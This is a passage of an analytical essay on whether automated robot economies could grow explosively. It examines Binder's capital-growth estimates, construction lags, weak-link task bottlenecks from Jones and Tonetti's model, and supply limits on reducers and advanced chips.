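Binder's figures allow a rough estimate of how far the production of capital could fall before growth stops. Equipment and buildings each make up about half of the capital in his tables. Equipment typically wears out at 15% a year and buildings at 3%, so the average is about 9%. Adding this to a growth rate gives the amount of new capital the economy can produce each year, as a share of its existing capital. Dividing that share by 9% gives the factor by which production would have to fall to stop growth.

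| Binder's case | Growth rate | Further cut in output per unit of capital that would stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency use, central costs, full reinvestment | 0.79 | about 10-fold |
| The same, with dearer mining and energy and with lags | 0.59 | about 7.5-fold |
| The same, with consumption | 0.32 | about 4.5-fold |
| Present plant use, with all of these frictions | 0.23 | about 3.5-fold |

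These multiples are only a rough guide, because the base equation approximates lags and savings. They suggest that the published estimates are comfortably, but not enormously, far from the threshold. In the last two cases, a further cut of roughly threefold would bring growth down to the present 3% a year, and several moderate errors in the same direction could together produce a cut that large.

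The error in the cost of computing could be larger. Binder's central case uses researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a quadrillion calculations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. But Carlsmith's plausible range covers four powers of ten, so the true requirement could be about 100 times higher, and Binder's table goes up to only ten times. In that table, the time the economy needs to produce as much capital as it already has rises roughly in line with the combined cost of robots and computing. If that pattern held and both costs rose a hundredfold, the economy would grow about 3% a year at the emergency level of plant use.

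That is a long way to extrapolate, and robots are unlikely to cost $3 million each, so a hundredfold rise in computing costs alone should slow growth less. Binder also notes that the cost of running AI at any given level of ability has been falling rapidly, in which case expensive computing would hold back growth only for a while. Still, Carlsmith estimated how much computing should be enough in principle, and the first AI systems able to do all human work may be much less efficient.

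A low savings rate could bring growth close to the threshold even if the technology works as expected. If people in the first case of the table consumed four-fifths of output, as Americans do now, the automated economy would reinvest about 18% of the value of its capital each year and lose 9% to wear. It would then grow by about 9% a year and double in eight years. If they consumed nine-tenths, it would barely grow.

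## Delays before growth starts and delays in every cycle

The simplest growth calculations treat new capital as productive as soon as it is made, but real factories take months or years to build. Sceptics often present these delays as one objection, although they include both one-off delays and delays that recur in every cycle.

Spreading a new technology, retooling old plants and building the first new ones mostly cause one-off delays, but construction, delivery and commissioning (the testing and adjustment a plant needs before it runs properly) take time in every cycle.

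### What a recurring lag does to growth

The effect is easiest to see in an economy that reinvests everything and has no wear. It makes a units of output a year per unit of capital, K, and new capital takes L years to start work. The capital entering service today is therefore the output of L years ago:

dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If the economy grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of exp(−gL), where exp(x) means e^x and e is about 2.718. Dividing both sides by today's capital gives

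g = a × exp(−gL)

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same equation for a simple model of construction time. Because g appears on both sides, finding it takes trial and error or a computer. In the table below, a is 0.8, close to Binder's growth rate before lags. The last column shows the doubling time if machines were ten times as productive.

| Lag | Growth rate | Doubling time | Doubling time with a = 8 |
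|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.9 years | 0.09 years |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |

A lag much shorter than the doubling time barely matters. A one-month lag, for example, lowers the growth rate only from 0.80 to 0.75. A long lag largely determines the growth rate, which is then very roughly ln(aL)/L. Productivity appears in that formula only as a logarithm, so better machines help much less. They increase what each round of building delivers, but each round still takes just as long. Making machines ten times as productive speeds up growth tenfold with no lag, fourfold with a six-month lag, and only twofold with a ten-year lag.

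A lag alone cannot bring growth to zero. If g were zero, exp(−gL) would equal one, and the equation would hold only if a were zero too. The slower an economy grows, the less it loses by waiting, because it was already nearly as large when it started building as it is now. With a = 0.8, a fifty-year lag would still leave growth of 5.4% a year, and only a lag of about a century would reduce growth to today's 3%.

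Wear changes these figures but not the conclusion. If capital wears out at a rate d, the equation becomes g = a × exp(−gL) − d. Growth stops only if a is no larger than d, the same threshold as in an economy without lags. If 9% of capital wore out each year, the economy with the fifty-year lag would grow by about 3.7% a year.

### How long new capital takes

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds lags to all 398 industries, with one lag for structures and another for everything else, which is mostly equipment. The growth rates below assume round-the-clock staffing and the central estimate of robot costs.

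| Lag for structures | Growth rate with no equipment lag | Growth rate with a six-month equipment lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The detailed model gives nearly the same results as the one-line equation. If everything takes six months, the model gives a growth rate of 0.58 and the equation gives 0.59. A two-year lag lowers growth less in the table than in the equation when it applies only to structures, which make up about half of the capital.

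The average lag is shorter than the construction time because builders commit materials gradually. In a two-year project, the first concrete sits unused for two years but the last machine is used almost immediately, so the average lag is about one year. The table's two-year lag therefore represents a four-year construction project. Binder says that most factories now take one to two years to build and the fastest large ones take about six months. He thinks robot crews working day and night could cut this to three to six months.

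At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of a factory. An economy growing at 0.8 a year would expand about fivefold in that time, so it would lose far more from the delay.

In the third part of the series, Binder gives each industry its own production time. He counts only how long manufacturers take to make something, which can be much shorter than the time customers wait for it. A large power transformer takes about three months to build, but manufacturers have several years of orders to fill. Leaving out the queue makes sense if all industries grow at the same rate, because supply would keep up with orders. It makes less sense for the first few years, when some industries would be far too small to meet demand.

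Binder then assumes that advanced AI would eliminate regulatory delays and match the fastest physical work yet demonstrated. The resulting growth rate is 0.68, a doubling time of about one year. The extra detail changes little, since the simpler division into structures and equipment, with similar lags, gives 0.63 as quoted in the third part, or 0.66 in the first part's table.

Some processes would be hard to speed up. Binder's list includes curing heat-resistant furnace linings, hardening concrete, conditioning catalysts, biological growth, and reducing the share of defective chips at a new chip plant. The table gives some of his production times, along with shortened times calculated from the reductions he assumes.

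| Process | Time today | Time with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making steel | 3 days | 1 day |
| Making aluminium or cement | 1 week | 2–3 days |
| Processing advanced chips | 90 days | 30 days |
| Growing crops | 60 days | 48 days |
| Harvesting and milling timber | 90 days | 72 days |
| Curing precast concrete | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Growing cells for biological medicines | 30–60 days | 30–60 days |

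A two-week curing time makes little difference to an economy that doubles every year. The time it takes to build factories, offices and other nonresidential buildings matters much more, because they make up over a third of the capital and take the longest to finish.

The threefold reduction for chips looks optimistic. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by a specialist in reducing chip defects, accepts that AI could do engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster. Even so, if engineering took six months of an 18-month project and physical work took the rest, instant engineering would shorten the project by only a third.

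Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares lags across the feedback loops that could speed up AI progress. Software probably has the shortest lag, since training a leading new AI system takes about three months, and chip production probably has the longest. Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought gives the longer lag in robot production as one reason an industrial explosion would be slower than an intelligence explosion.

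The equation assumes that the lag stays constant as the economy grows, which may not be true. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how waits lengthen as AI companies spend more on computing. A company can rent a few million dollars' worth of chips almost immediately. If it buys tens of thousands of chips, it has to negotiate the purchase and wait for delivery. Further expansion requires new data centres and chip plants, which take several years to build.

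If robot factories followed this pattern, construction time would increasingly slow growth. However, the delays Epoch AI describes depend largely on the size of each project. An economy twice as large could build twice as many ordinary factories at once, each in the same time as before. Delays would lengthen if the economy needed ever larger plants, or if all the projects competed for the same few suppliers.

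### From today's economy to rapid growth

An automated economy would have to shift towards heavy industry before it could grow at its maximum rate. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long that shift would take.

The model divides the US economy into 71 groups of industries and starts on the day when machines can do all the work. An imaginary planner decides which industries to expand. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, production of each good has to cover what the other industries use, and people's consumption can't fall below its present level. The turnpike theorem implies that the planner's final goal hardly affects the best plan over a long enough period. Whether the goal is more electricity or more shoes, the best plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end.

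Machinery and metals double within months because their present output is small compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities, mainly electricity, take the longest to double. They are already a large industry, so there is less spare output to redirect to them, and power stations need a lot of capital. Since everything needs energy, Binder uses utilities as his best single measure of the size of the economy.

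The next table shows how long utilities take to double when plants run around the clock and the planner may invest as much as possible.

| Construction lag | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 6 months | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 2.2 years |

In Binder's summary of the results, electricity output takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. The first doubling is slower largely because the economy makes too few capital goods at the start. Once the economy has approached the right mix, growth settles near its maximum rate.

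A six-month lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling but only half a year to the second. Early on, the waits probably happen one after another. Machine makers need new plants before they can equip the metal and component makers, which have to expand before anyone can build many more power stations. Only the half-year delay would recur in every doubling.

Lower investment would slow the transition only modestly. With a six-month lag, capping investment at half of output lengthens the first doubling from 4.1 to 4.3 years. A cap of 30%, about today's rate before subtracting depreciation, lengthens it to 5.3 years. Investing more than about 70% of output would bring no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods could not expand any faster.

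Converting old buildings and equipment would help even less, saving at most a few months. People still need most of what the existing capital produces, and much of the spare capital is housing, which is little use for making machines.

Binder's simpler model, in which the ordinary economy invests a fixed amount each year in a separate automated sector, shows why the size of that investment matters so little. If the sector starts with nothing, grows at rate r and receives I each year, its capital after t years is

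K = (I/r) × (exp(rt) − 1)

Rearranging gives the time it needs to reach any target size K*:

T = ln(1 + rK*/I) / r

Halving I adds at most one doubling time to T, because a sector half as large needs one more doubling to catch up. So if the sector doubles about once a year, investing 130 times less, or about seven halvings, adds only about seven years to T.

Both models probably make the transition look smoother than it would be. Real investors would not coordinate as well as a planner, and they might hesitate before committing money or need time to learn how to run automated construction sites. But companies might have moved much of their investment into automation before machines could do every job. Binder mentions hesitation, learning and advance investment but doesn't estimate their size.

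### What past expansions suggest

Historical cases provide a partial check on how quickly manufacturers can respond to demand. Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which a sudden rise in demand made producers of complex goods expand. The table compares yearly growth before and after each shock, with doubling times calculated from the growth rate after the shock.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
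|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1-fold | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1-fold | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

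Denain and Rivière conclude that such shocks raise the yearly growth multiple by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2. Their range leaves out the largest change in the table, for rubber, and the smallest, for drones. Applying the range to present trends gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots.

American tank production doubled about every six months during the war, which makes Binder's early growth in machinery seem less far-fetched. But governments achieved this partly by moving workers, materials and car plants from other uses. Such transfers can rapidly expand output of one product or correct a poor mix of industries, but they cannot keep doubling the whole economy. The rubber industry also took four years to build from almost nothing, despite huge government spending.

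Factory construction times are more direct evidence of lags. In China, companies can open a new factory in 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant can take as little as 6 to 10 months. Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

Tesla's Shanghai factory shows the difference between a finished building and a working plant. Binder says construction took 168 days, or five and a half months, while Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. A forecast based only on construction time would leave out almost a third of that period.

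Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the plants would take 40,000 construction workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. Those numbers seem manageable, but the estimate of floor space depends partly on Agility's RoboFab, a humanoid factory in the United States, reaching 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. That would be at least 12 times its present output of 150 to 500.

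Denain and Rivière's 2030 scenario starts with a surge in demand at the end of 2027. Extending the historical pattern would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of joint gearboxes lowers the estimate. Much of 2028 would go into building capacity, leaving only about two years of rapid production. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

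Binder's transition model reaches a total of about 20 million robots in its fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. The fourth-year figure is broadly compatible with the upper part of the 2030 range. Later figures can't be compared because the scenario mostly leaves out robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production. Their evidence therefore bears mainly on the one-off delay at the start and on how long people take to build a factory.

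### Does slow adoption only postpone growth?

Slow adoption could cause the longest one-off delay. Binder thinks it would at worst postpone an industrial explosion. He argues that a few more years would hardly matter, since nobody knows whether AI able to do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects adoption to be quick, more like the arrival of skilled workers than the spread of cars or trains, and notes that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did.

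The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer wait. They argued in 2025 that AI would take decades to spread through the economy because people and institutions change slowly. Even if Binder is right that such a delay only postpones the explosion, its length matters. If yearly doublings began after a 30-year wait, 1,000-fold growth would take 40 years instead of ten, and the explosion would fall entirely outside a 20-year forecast.

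Slow adoption in most of the economy would delay the explosion less if one self-sufficient group of mines, power stations and factories automated early. If that group started with 0.1% of world output and doubled every year, it would match the rest of the economy in about ten years, even if every hospital, school and law firm still worked as it does today. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would have to apply to heavy industry almost everywhere to postpone the explosion by decades. It might, since mines and power stations depend on permits, financing and public acceptance, but evidence of slow adoption in offices or hospitals would not show that it does.

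Adoption could also be slow inside the industrial loop. Suppose companies automated its tasks at a steady pace over 30 years, and workers moved to the tasks that remained. If human labour were the only limit, output could double by year 15 and grow tenfold by year 27. The growth rate in year t would be 1/(30 − t), which is about 3% at first, about 7% halfway through, and above 30% only in the last three and a half years. Decades of modest growth would be weak evidence against a later explosion, because slow but complete adoption would produce the same pattern.

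Slow adoption would be a recurring lag if each new generation of machines needed its own long period of testing and persuasion. If every new machine had to wait ten years to enter service, an economy with a = 0.8 would double every 4.3 years. But companies could keep copying the machines they already trusted while they tested new designs, in which case slow adoption would delay improvements but not copying.

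## Inputs that the machines cannot make

A missing input can stop growth, while long delays only slow it. If an essential task needs people and nothing can replace them, output is limited no matter how many robots there are. This is the economists' strongest objection to an industrial explosion, and the same reasoning applies to any part that robot factories must buy from outside.

### How human tasks cap output

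Economists usually express the objection with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Suppose M is the output of all the tasks that machines do and H is the output of the tasks that need people. Both are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. Total output is

Y = [(1 − h) × M^((σ−1)/σ) + h × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here h is the weight of the human tasks, which equals their initial share of total costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If human tasks become 1% more expensive relative to machine tasks, producers reduce the ratio of human to machine tasks they use by about σ%.

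When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As machine output grows without limit, M raised to a negative power shrinks to zero, and the first term disappears. The second term sets the ceiling:

Highest possible Y = H × (1/h)^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the ceiling when human tasks have 5% of the weight and their output stays at today's level.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling, relative to today's output | Doublings before the ceiling |
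|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1-fold | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | about 1,100-fold | 10 |
| 0.8 | 160,000-fold | 17 |

Output has no ceiling if the elasticity is 1 or more. Below 1, the elasticity usually matters much more than the weight. At an elasticity of 0.2, halving the weight from 5% to 2.5% raises the ceiling only from 2.1-fold to 2.5-fold, while keeping the weight at 5% and raising the elasticity to 0.5 raises it to 20-fold. So two people who agree that 5% of tasks will always need human workers could still disagree about whether the ceiling is a few years away or irrelevant.

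Growth would slow well before output reached the ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 20-fold rise in machine output raises total output only tenfold, and a 100-fold rise raises it 17-fold. By the time total output has grown tenfold, human tasks take up about half of all spending, up from 5% at the start.

This shift in spending is an example of cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow ones become relatively expensive and take a larger share of spending. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They argued that growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what an economy does well. Their model still allows explosive growth if AI takes over every task in both production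 and research.

### The weak-links forecast

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), gives the most detailed recent version of the argument. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits what the others can achieve. In their model, firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. Machines then improve at that task faster than people would have.

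Jones and Tonetti's main estimate of the elasticity is 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits, because the studies also pick up firms automating new tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute than it is within a fixed set of tasks. They also note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computing equipment's share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

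To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti estimate how many tasks machines did in each decade. They find that machines across US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, US business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

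Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. One continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, and the other assumes machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | about 2.5% a year by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
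| If machines eventually do every task | growth explodes, but looks no different for the first 75 years | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people always do some tasks | growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year | growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year |

The equations no longer describe a real economy once income becomes infinite, but the timing is still informative. Even with the faster setting, growth takes decades to explode because machines take over the last human tasks slowly. The 0.5% in the bottom row is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their own tasks, and they chose it largely by judgement.

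The historical estimates are less secure than the logic. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines did in each decade. If automation actually proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their forecasts also changed between drafts. In January, they used an elasticity of 0.5 and found that output in 2060 would be 19% higher with accelerating growth than with steady growth. In March, after lowering the elasticity to 0.3 and making other revisions, they found it would be 13% higher.

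Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, describes a fast scenario in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

Once machines can do every task in the weak-links model, output depends only on capital and its productivity. This is the base equation with *a* rising, so Jones and Tonetti end up with an economy at least as explosive as Binder's. Their simulations challenge the assumption that such an economy will arrive soon. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise says that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

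The simulations also keep investment at 20% of output. At that rate, even full automation would produce slower growth than in Binder's calculations, most of which assume much more reinvestment.

### Would freed workers be enough?

In the first of his two replies, Binder estimates that workers freed from 19 of every 20 tasks could keep up with the remaining one until output had grown 20-fold.

This differs from the 3.6-fold ceiling in the table because the two calculations treat workers differently. In the table, the output of human tasks stays at today's level. If people instead start out spread evenly over 20 tasks and all move to one, H rises 20-fold and so does the ceiling.

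| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if workers stay where they are | Ceiling if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | no growth | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's figure is therefore the worst case if workers can move freely. It holds even if machines replace none of the remaining human work.

However, the figure depends on what "one task in 20" means. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of the tasks in US private business by 2023. If people ended up with 5% of all tasks, they would give up about three-quarters of the tasks they do now, and the labour available for each remaining task would rise only about fourfold. It would rise 20-fold only if people could give up 19 of every 20 hours of the work they do today.

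Workers would also have to learn the remaining task, and few accountants could quickly become specialists in chip defects. If only one freed worker in ten could make the change, the human input would rise 2.9-fold instead of 20-fold. If other inputs could not substitute for it, output could also rise at most 2.9-fold.

On the other hand, the last tasks might need relatively little labour. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, based on Moravec's paradox that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects. If the assumption holds, the last 5% of human tasks would take up less than 5% of human working time, so moving the freed workers to those tasks would raise output by more.

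#### Automating the last tasks in time

Binder's first reply also works only if engineers automate the remaining tasks before the freed workers run out. At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes 4.3 years. Starting from today's mix of industries, it would probably take closer to a decade, because the first few doublings are slow.

After that, the requirement becomes much stricter. With no substitution and a fixed workforce, output can double only if each unit needs half as much human work. To keep output doubling every year, engineers would have to halve the remaining human share every year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms have automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in private business, and 4.2% in the computer industry. At 4.2% a year, the human share takes 16 years to halve, so output would also take 16 years to double, or about 12 years with an elasticity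 of 0.3.

The historical pace is a poor guide to what would happen if AI could do 19 out of 20 tasks. Such an economy would have far more engineering labour than any before it, and the wages of the last human workers would rise, making it very profitable to replace them. But the remaining tasks would be the ones that every earlier attempt had failed to automate. Binder's expectation that engineers would automate them in time is plausible, but neither his argument nor the historical record shows that they would.

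If engineers automated the last task a few years late, the ceiling would only delay growth. Suppose output hit the ceiling in year 10, after growing 20-fold, and engineers automated the last task in year 15. Output would stall for about five years, then resume doubling at its earlier pace. Output would level off less abruptly if engineers automated the last tasks one by one.

#### Counting only industrial tasks

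Binder's second reply is that the loop contains only industrial tasks, so it does not need machines that can do childcare or live music. He accepts that cost disease will make human services expensive relative to manufactured goods, but says this would not stop physical production from growing.

The reply works well against some of the usual examples. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may keep doing for decades: calming a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only the wiring and perhaps the negotiation are part of the loop, and robots could construct new buildings with wiring designed for them to install.

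Both sides could be right about growth because they forecast different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast income, which includes everything people buy. Binder forecasts the physical output of machines, materials and energy. If people spent most of their money on human services, measured income might grow slowly while the number of factories doubled every year. Whether anyone would want so many factories is a separate question.

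But leaving out services does not show that the remaining tasks are easy to automate. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines do more than 85% of the tasks in making computers and electronics, compared with about half in shops, which suggests industry is further along in automation. Still, weak links matter in factories too. If carmakers had stopped automating new tasks in 1987, they would have lost at least 57% of their later productivity growth.

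Substitution may also be harder inside the loop than in the economy as a whole. A family can spend less on restaurants and more on furniture, but a power station without a working control system produces nothing. Binder's main calculation keeps production methods fixed, so the elasticity of substitution between inputs is zero. One missing industrial task would therefore reduce output more in his model than in Jones and Tonetti's. The second reply excludes many weak links, but any that remain in industry would be more serious.

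### Hands-on know-how

The most likely weak links in industry are skills that people learn through practice and find hard to write down, so a robot could not learn them from instructions alone. An experienced welder can tell from the look and sound of a weld whether it is going wrong, and a technician in a chip plant may know which machine tends to drift out of adjustment.

Such skills are a large part of what makes advanced equipment expensive. The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, by an engineer who builds AI systems, gives the example of medical MRI scanners, which often cost more than $1 million. Much of the price comes from the specialised equipment needed to make the magnet and from the skilled work of designing and building a small number of machines. The engineer got this breakdown from an AI model and does not trust the details. If it is roughly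 right, AI with these skills could make complex equipment much cheaper, but without them the robot factories could not make it at all.

How know-how affects growth depends on how AI learns it:

- **AI learns it once.** Engineers can copy a trained control system to every suitable robot, whereas each human apprentice has to start again. The learning period is a one-off delay.
- **AI has to learn it again at every plant.** New chip plants, for example, need a period of adjustment before they produce few defects. If each plant differs enough from the last, learning becomes a recurring lag.
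- **AI never learns it.** The economy depends on a limited number of skilled people, who set a ceiling.

Some evidence supports the first case. Binder reports that AI systems trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Denain and Rivière also say that better software has often made up for limited robot hardware. These results show that machines can learn skills through practice that nobody could write down. But repairing a furnace is much harder than folding laundry, and the results do not show how long the hardest industrial skills would take to learn.

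Skilled people could also keep the loop running while AI learned. A skill that took AI five years to learn would cause no delay if the people who had it had enough spare capacity for 20-fold growth and the economy needed ten years to grow that much. If the economy started with barely enough specialists, the same five years of learning could delay growth by nearly five years.

Judgement about what to build may be harder to hand over to machines than manual skill. A commenter on the forum post argued that people will want to keep deciding which products are useful, even if machines do all the production. Jones makes a similar point about research, where computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

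The need for human judgement does not necessarily cap output. A board does not need 1,000 times as long to approve a plan for 1,000 identical factories as to approve a plan for one. Human judgement would cap output only if people insisted on reviewing each factory separately, or if each new factory raised a question that AI could not answer.

### Parts from outside

Robot factories can also run short of parts. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts and inputs that a self-reproducing system can make.

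The idea was central to a NASA study in the summer of 1980, later published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. One team designed a factory that would begin as a "seed" of about 100 tons on the moon, mine lunar soil, and build a copy of itself in about a year. The designers had to consider whether the factory could make every type of part, enough of each, and fast enough. A factory that could make computer chips, but too slowly, would fail only the last test.

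In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas, who co-edited the NASA study, and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle surveyed machines that copy themselves. Such a machine can be useful without complete closure. A lunar factory could make its own heavy structures and import a few light, complicated parts, which engineers call "vitamins". Importing only 4% of the factory's mass would avoid most of the rocket launches needed to ship all of it.

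But a small import can still control long-run growth. Let K be the factory's capital, v the amount of imported parts in each new unit of capital, and I the yearly supply of imports. If the factory can make everything else quickly enough, its growth follows

dK/dt = I/v − d × K

where d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose the factory starts with 100 units of capital, imports make up 4% of each new unit, and 4 units of imports arrive every year. That is enough to build 100 new units a year. At first the factory nearly doubles in a year, which looks like the start of an explosion. But if imports never rise, it can still add only 100 units in later years, when it is much larger. With wear of 10% a year, it stops growing at 1,000 units, because all the imports then go into replacements.

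Raising closure from 96% to 98% would double this ceiling but would not remove it. If imports instead grew at a steady rate m, the factory would eventually settle at

K = I / (v × (m + d))

K is then proportional to I, so the factory cannot grow faster than its imports. If imports grow by 5% a year, so does the factory. Its long-run growth rate is the same whether it imports 4% of its parts or 1%.

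The same equation applies to human labour. If each unit of output needs a fixed amount of human work, however small, then labour is an import whose supply grows only as fast as the workforce.

The world economy has no outside supplier of parts. People and machines already make every gearbox and chip in use, so if AI could do all the work, the parts would have full closure in principle. Full closure would be harder for a single country or company. Binder's calculation for the United States leaves out trade, so it assumes that the country makes even the goods it now imports. A country that could not make its own advanced chips would be limited by what other countries would sell it, at least until it built that industry.

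### Gearboxes and chips

A part that machines can make does not permanently cap growth, even if the industry that makes it is small or slow to expand. Investors can put a larger share of new capital into that industry until its output keeps up with that of other industries. This slows growth somewhat, because the extra capital could have gone elsewhere.

Suppose an industry that uses 1% of all capital turns out to need ten times as much for the same output. Total capital requirements rise by 9%. In an economy that would otherwise grow at 0.9 a year (with a = 1, d = 0.1 and full reinvestment), growth falls to about 0.82, and the doubling time rises from about nine months to ten. An industry with a small share of capital can therefore be ten times as expensive to expand without slowing growth much, provided that more investment can expand it.

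#### Precision reducers

Precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, meet that condition reasonably well. Denain and Rivière estimate that each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The table lists the scarcest components in their low- to mid-range design.

| Component | Humanoids a year that current world supply could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
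| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders (which measure joint position) | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The limit of 500,000 humanoids a year comes from dividing the supply of reducers by the number each humanoid needs. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid uses six. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and each humanoid uses four. The true limit is lower because this calculation assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, when other industries would still want some.

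It would also be lower for robots with complex hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motors and the parts that transmit their motion) per hand. If other manufacturers built similar hands, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Simple grippers would avoid most of this demand, and Denain and Rivière think such grippers would be good enough for warehouses and light manufacturing.

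Reducer makers can build more plants. Reducers need accuracy to within micrometres, whereas chips need it to within nanometres, and reducer plants do not need clean rooms. On present plans, output should at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged, output could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. If that growth were spread from their April 2026 report to the end of 2030, output would double every 11 to 17 months.

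The figure of 500,000 humanoids reflects today's supply and is not a ceiling on growth. A shortage of reducers could delay the first few doublings of robot production. If reducer output then grew as fast as in the surge scenario, it would come close to supporting yearly doublings, even with people still running the plants. Other parts would also run short as production expanded. Doubling the supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers would raise the limit only to a million humanoids. At that point strain wave reducers would be just as scarce, and shortages of torque sensors and encoders would soon follow.

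#### Advanced chips

Chips are harder to classify. Binder pointed to their small share of capital and argued that the industry could offset long construction times by building more plants at once.

If the economy doubles every year and a chip plant takes three years to build, the industry has to start building plants today for an economy eight times larger. This ties up a lot of capital, but growth can continue. However, unless investors had anticipated the demand, nobody would have started the first plants three years before they were needed. The resulting shortage would cause a one-off delay, even if later growth were smooth.

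One commenter suggested that manufacturers could rapidly increase output of older types of chip but might struggle to make enough of the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced ones. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes those machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it depends on highly specialised suppliers. Binder conceded that his figures might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry category. We can infer little about how fast one specialised supplier can grow from a small share of total capital.

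Suppose ASML and its suppliers could double their output only every three years, whatever anyone paid them. The supply of advanced chips from outside the robot economy would then grow by 26% a year. If every robot needed a fixed number of these chips, the robot economy would eventually double every three years too. Growth would be three times slower than with yearly doublings but still exponential, and the economy would reach a ceiling only if chip output stopped growing.

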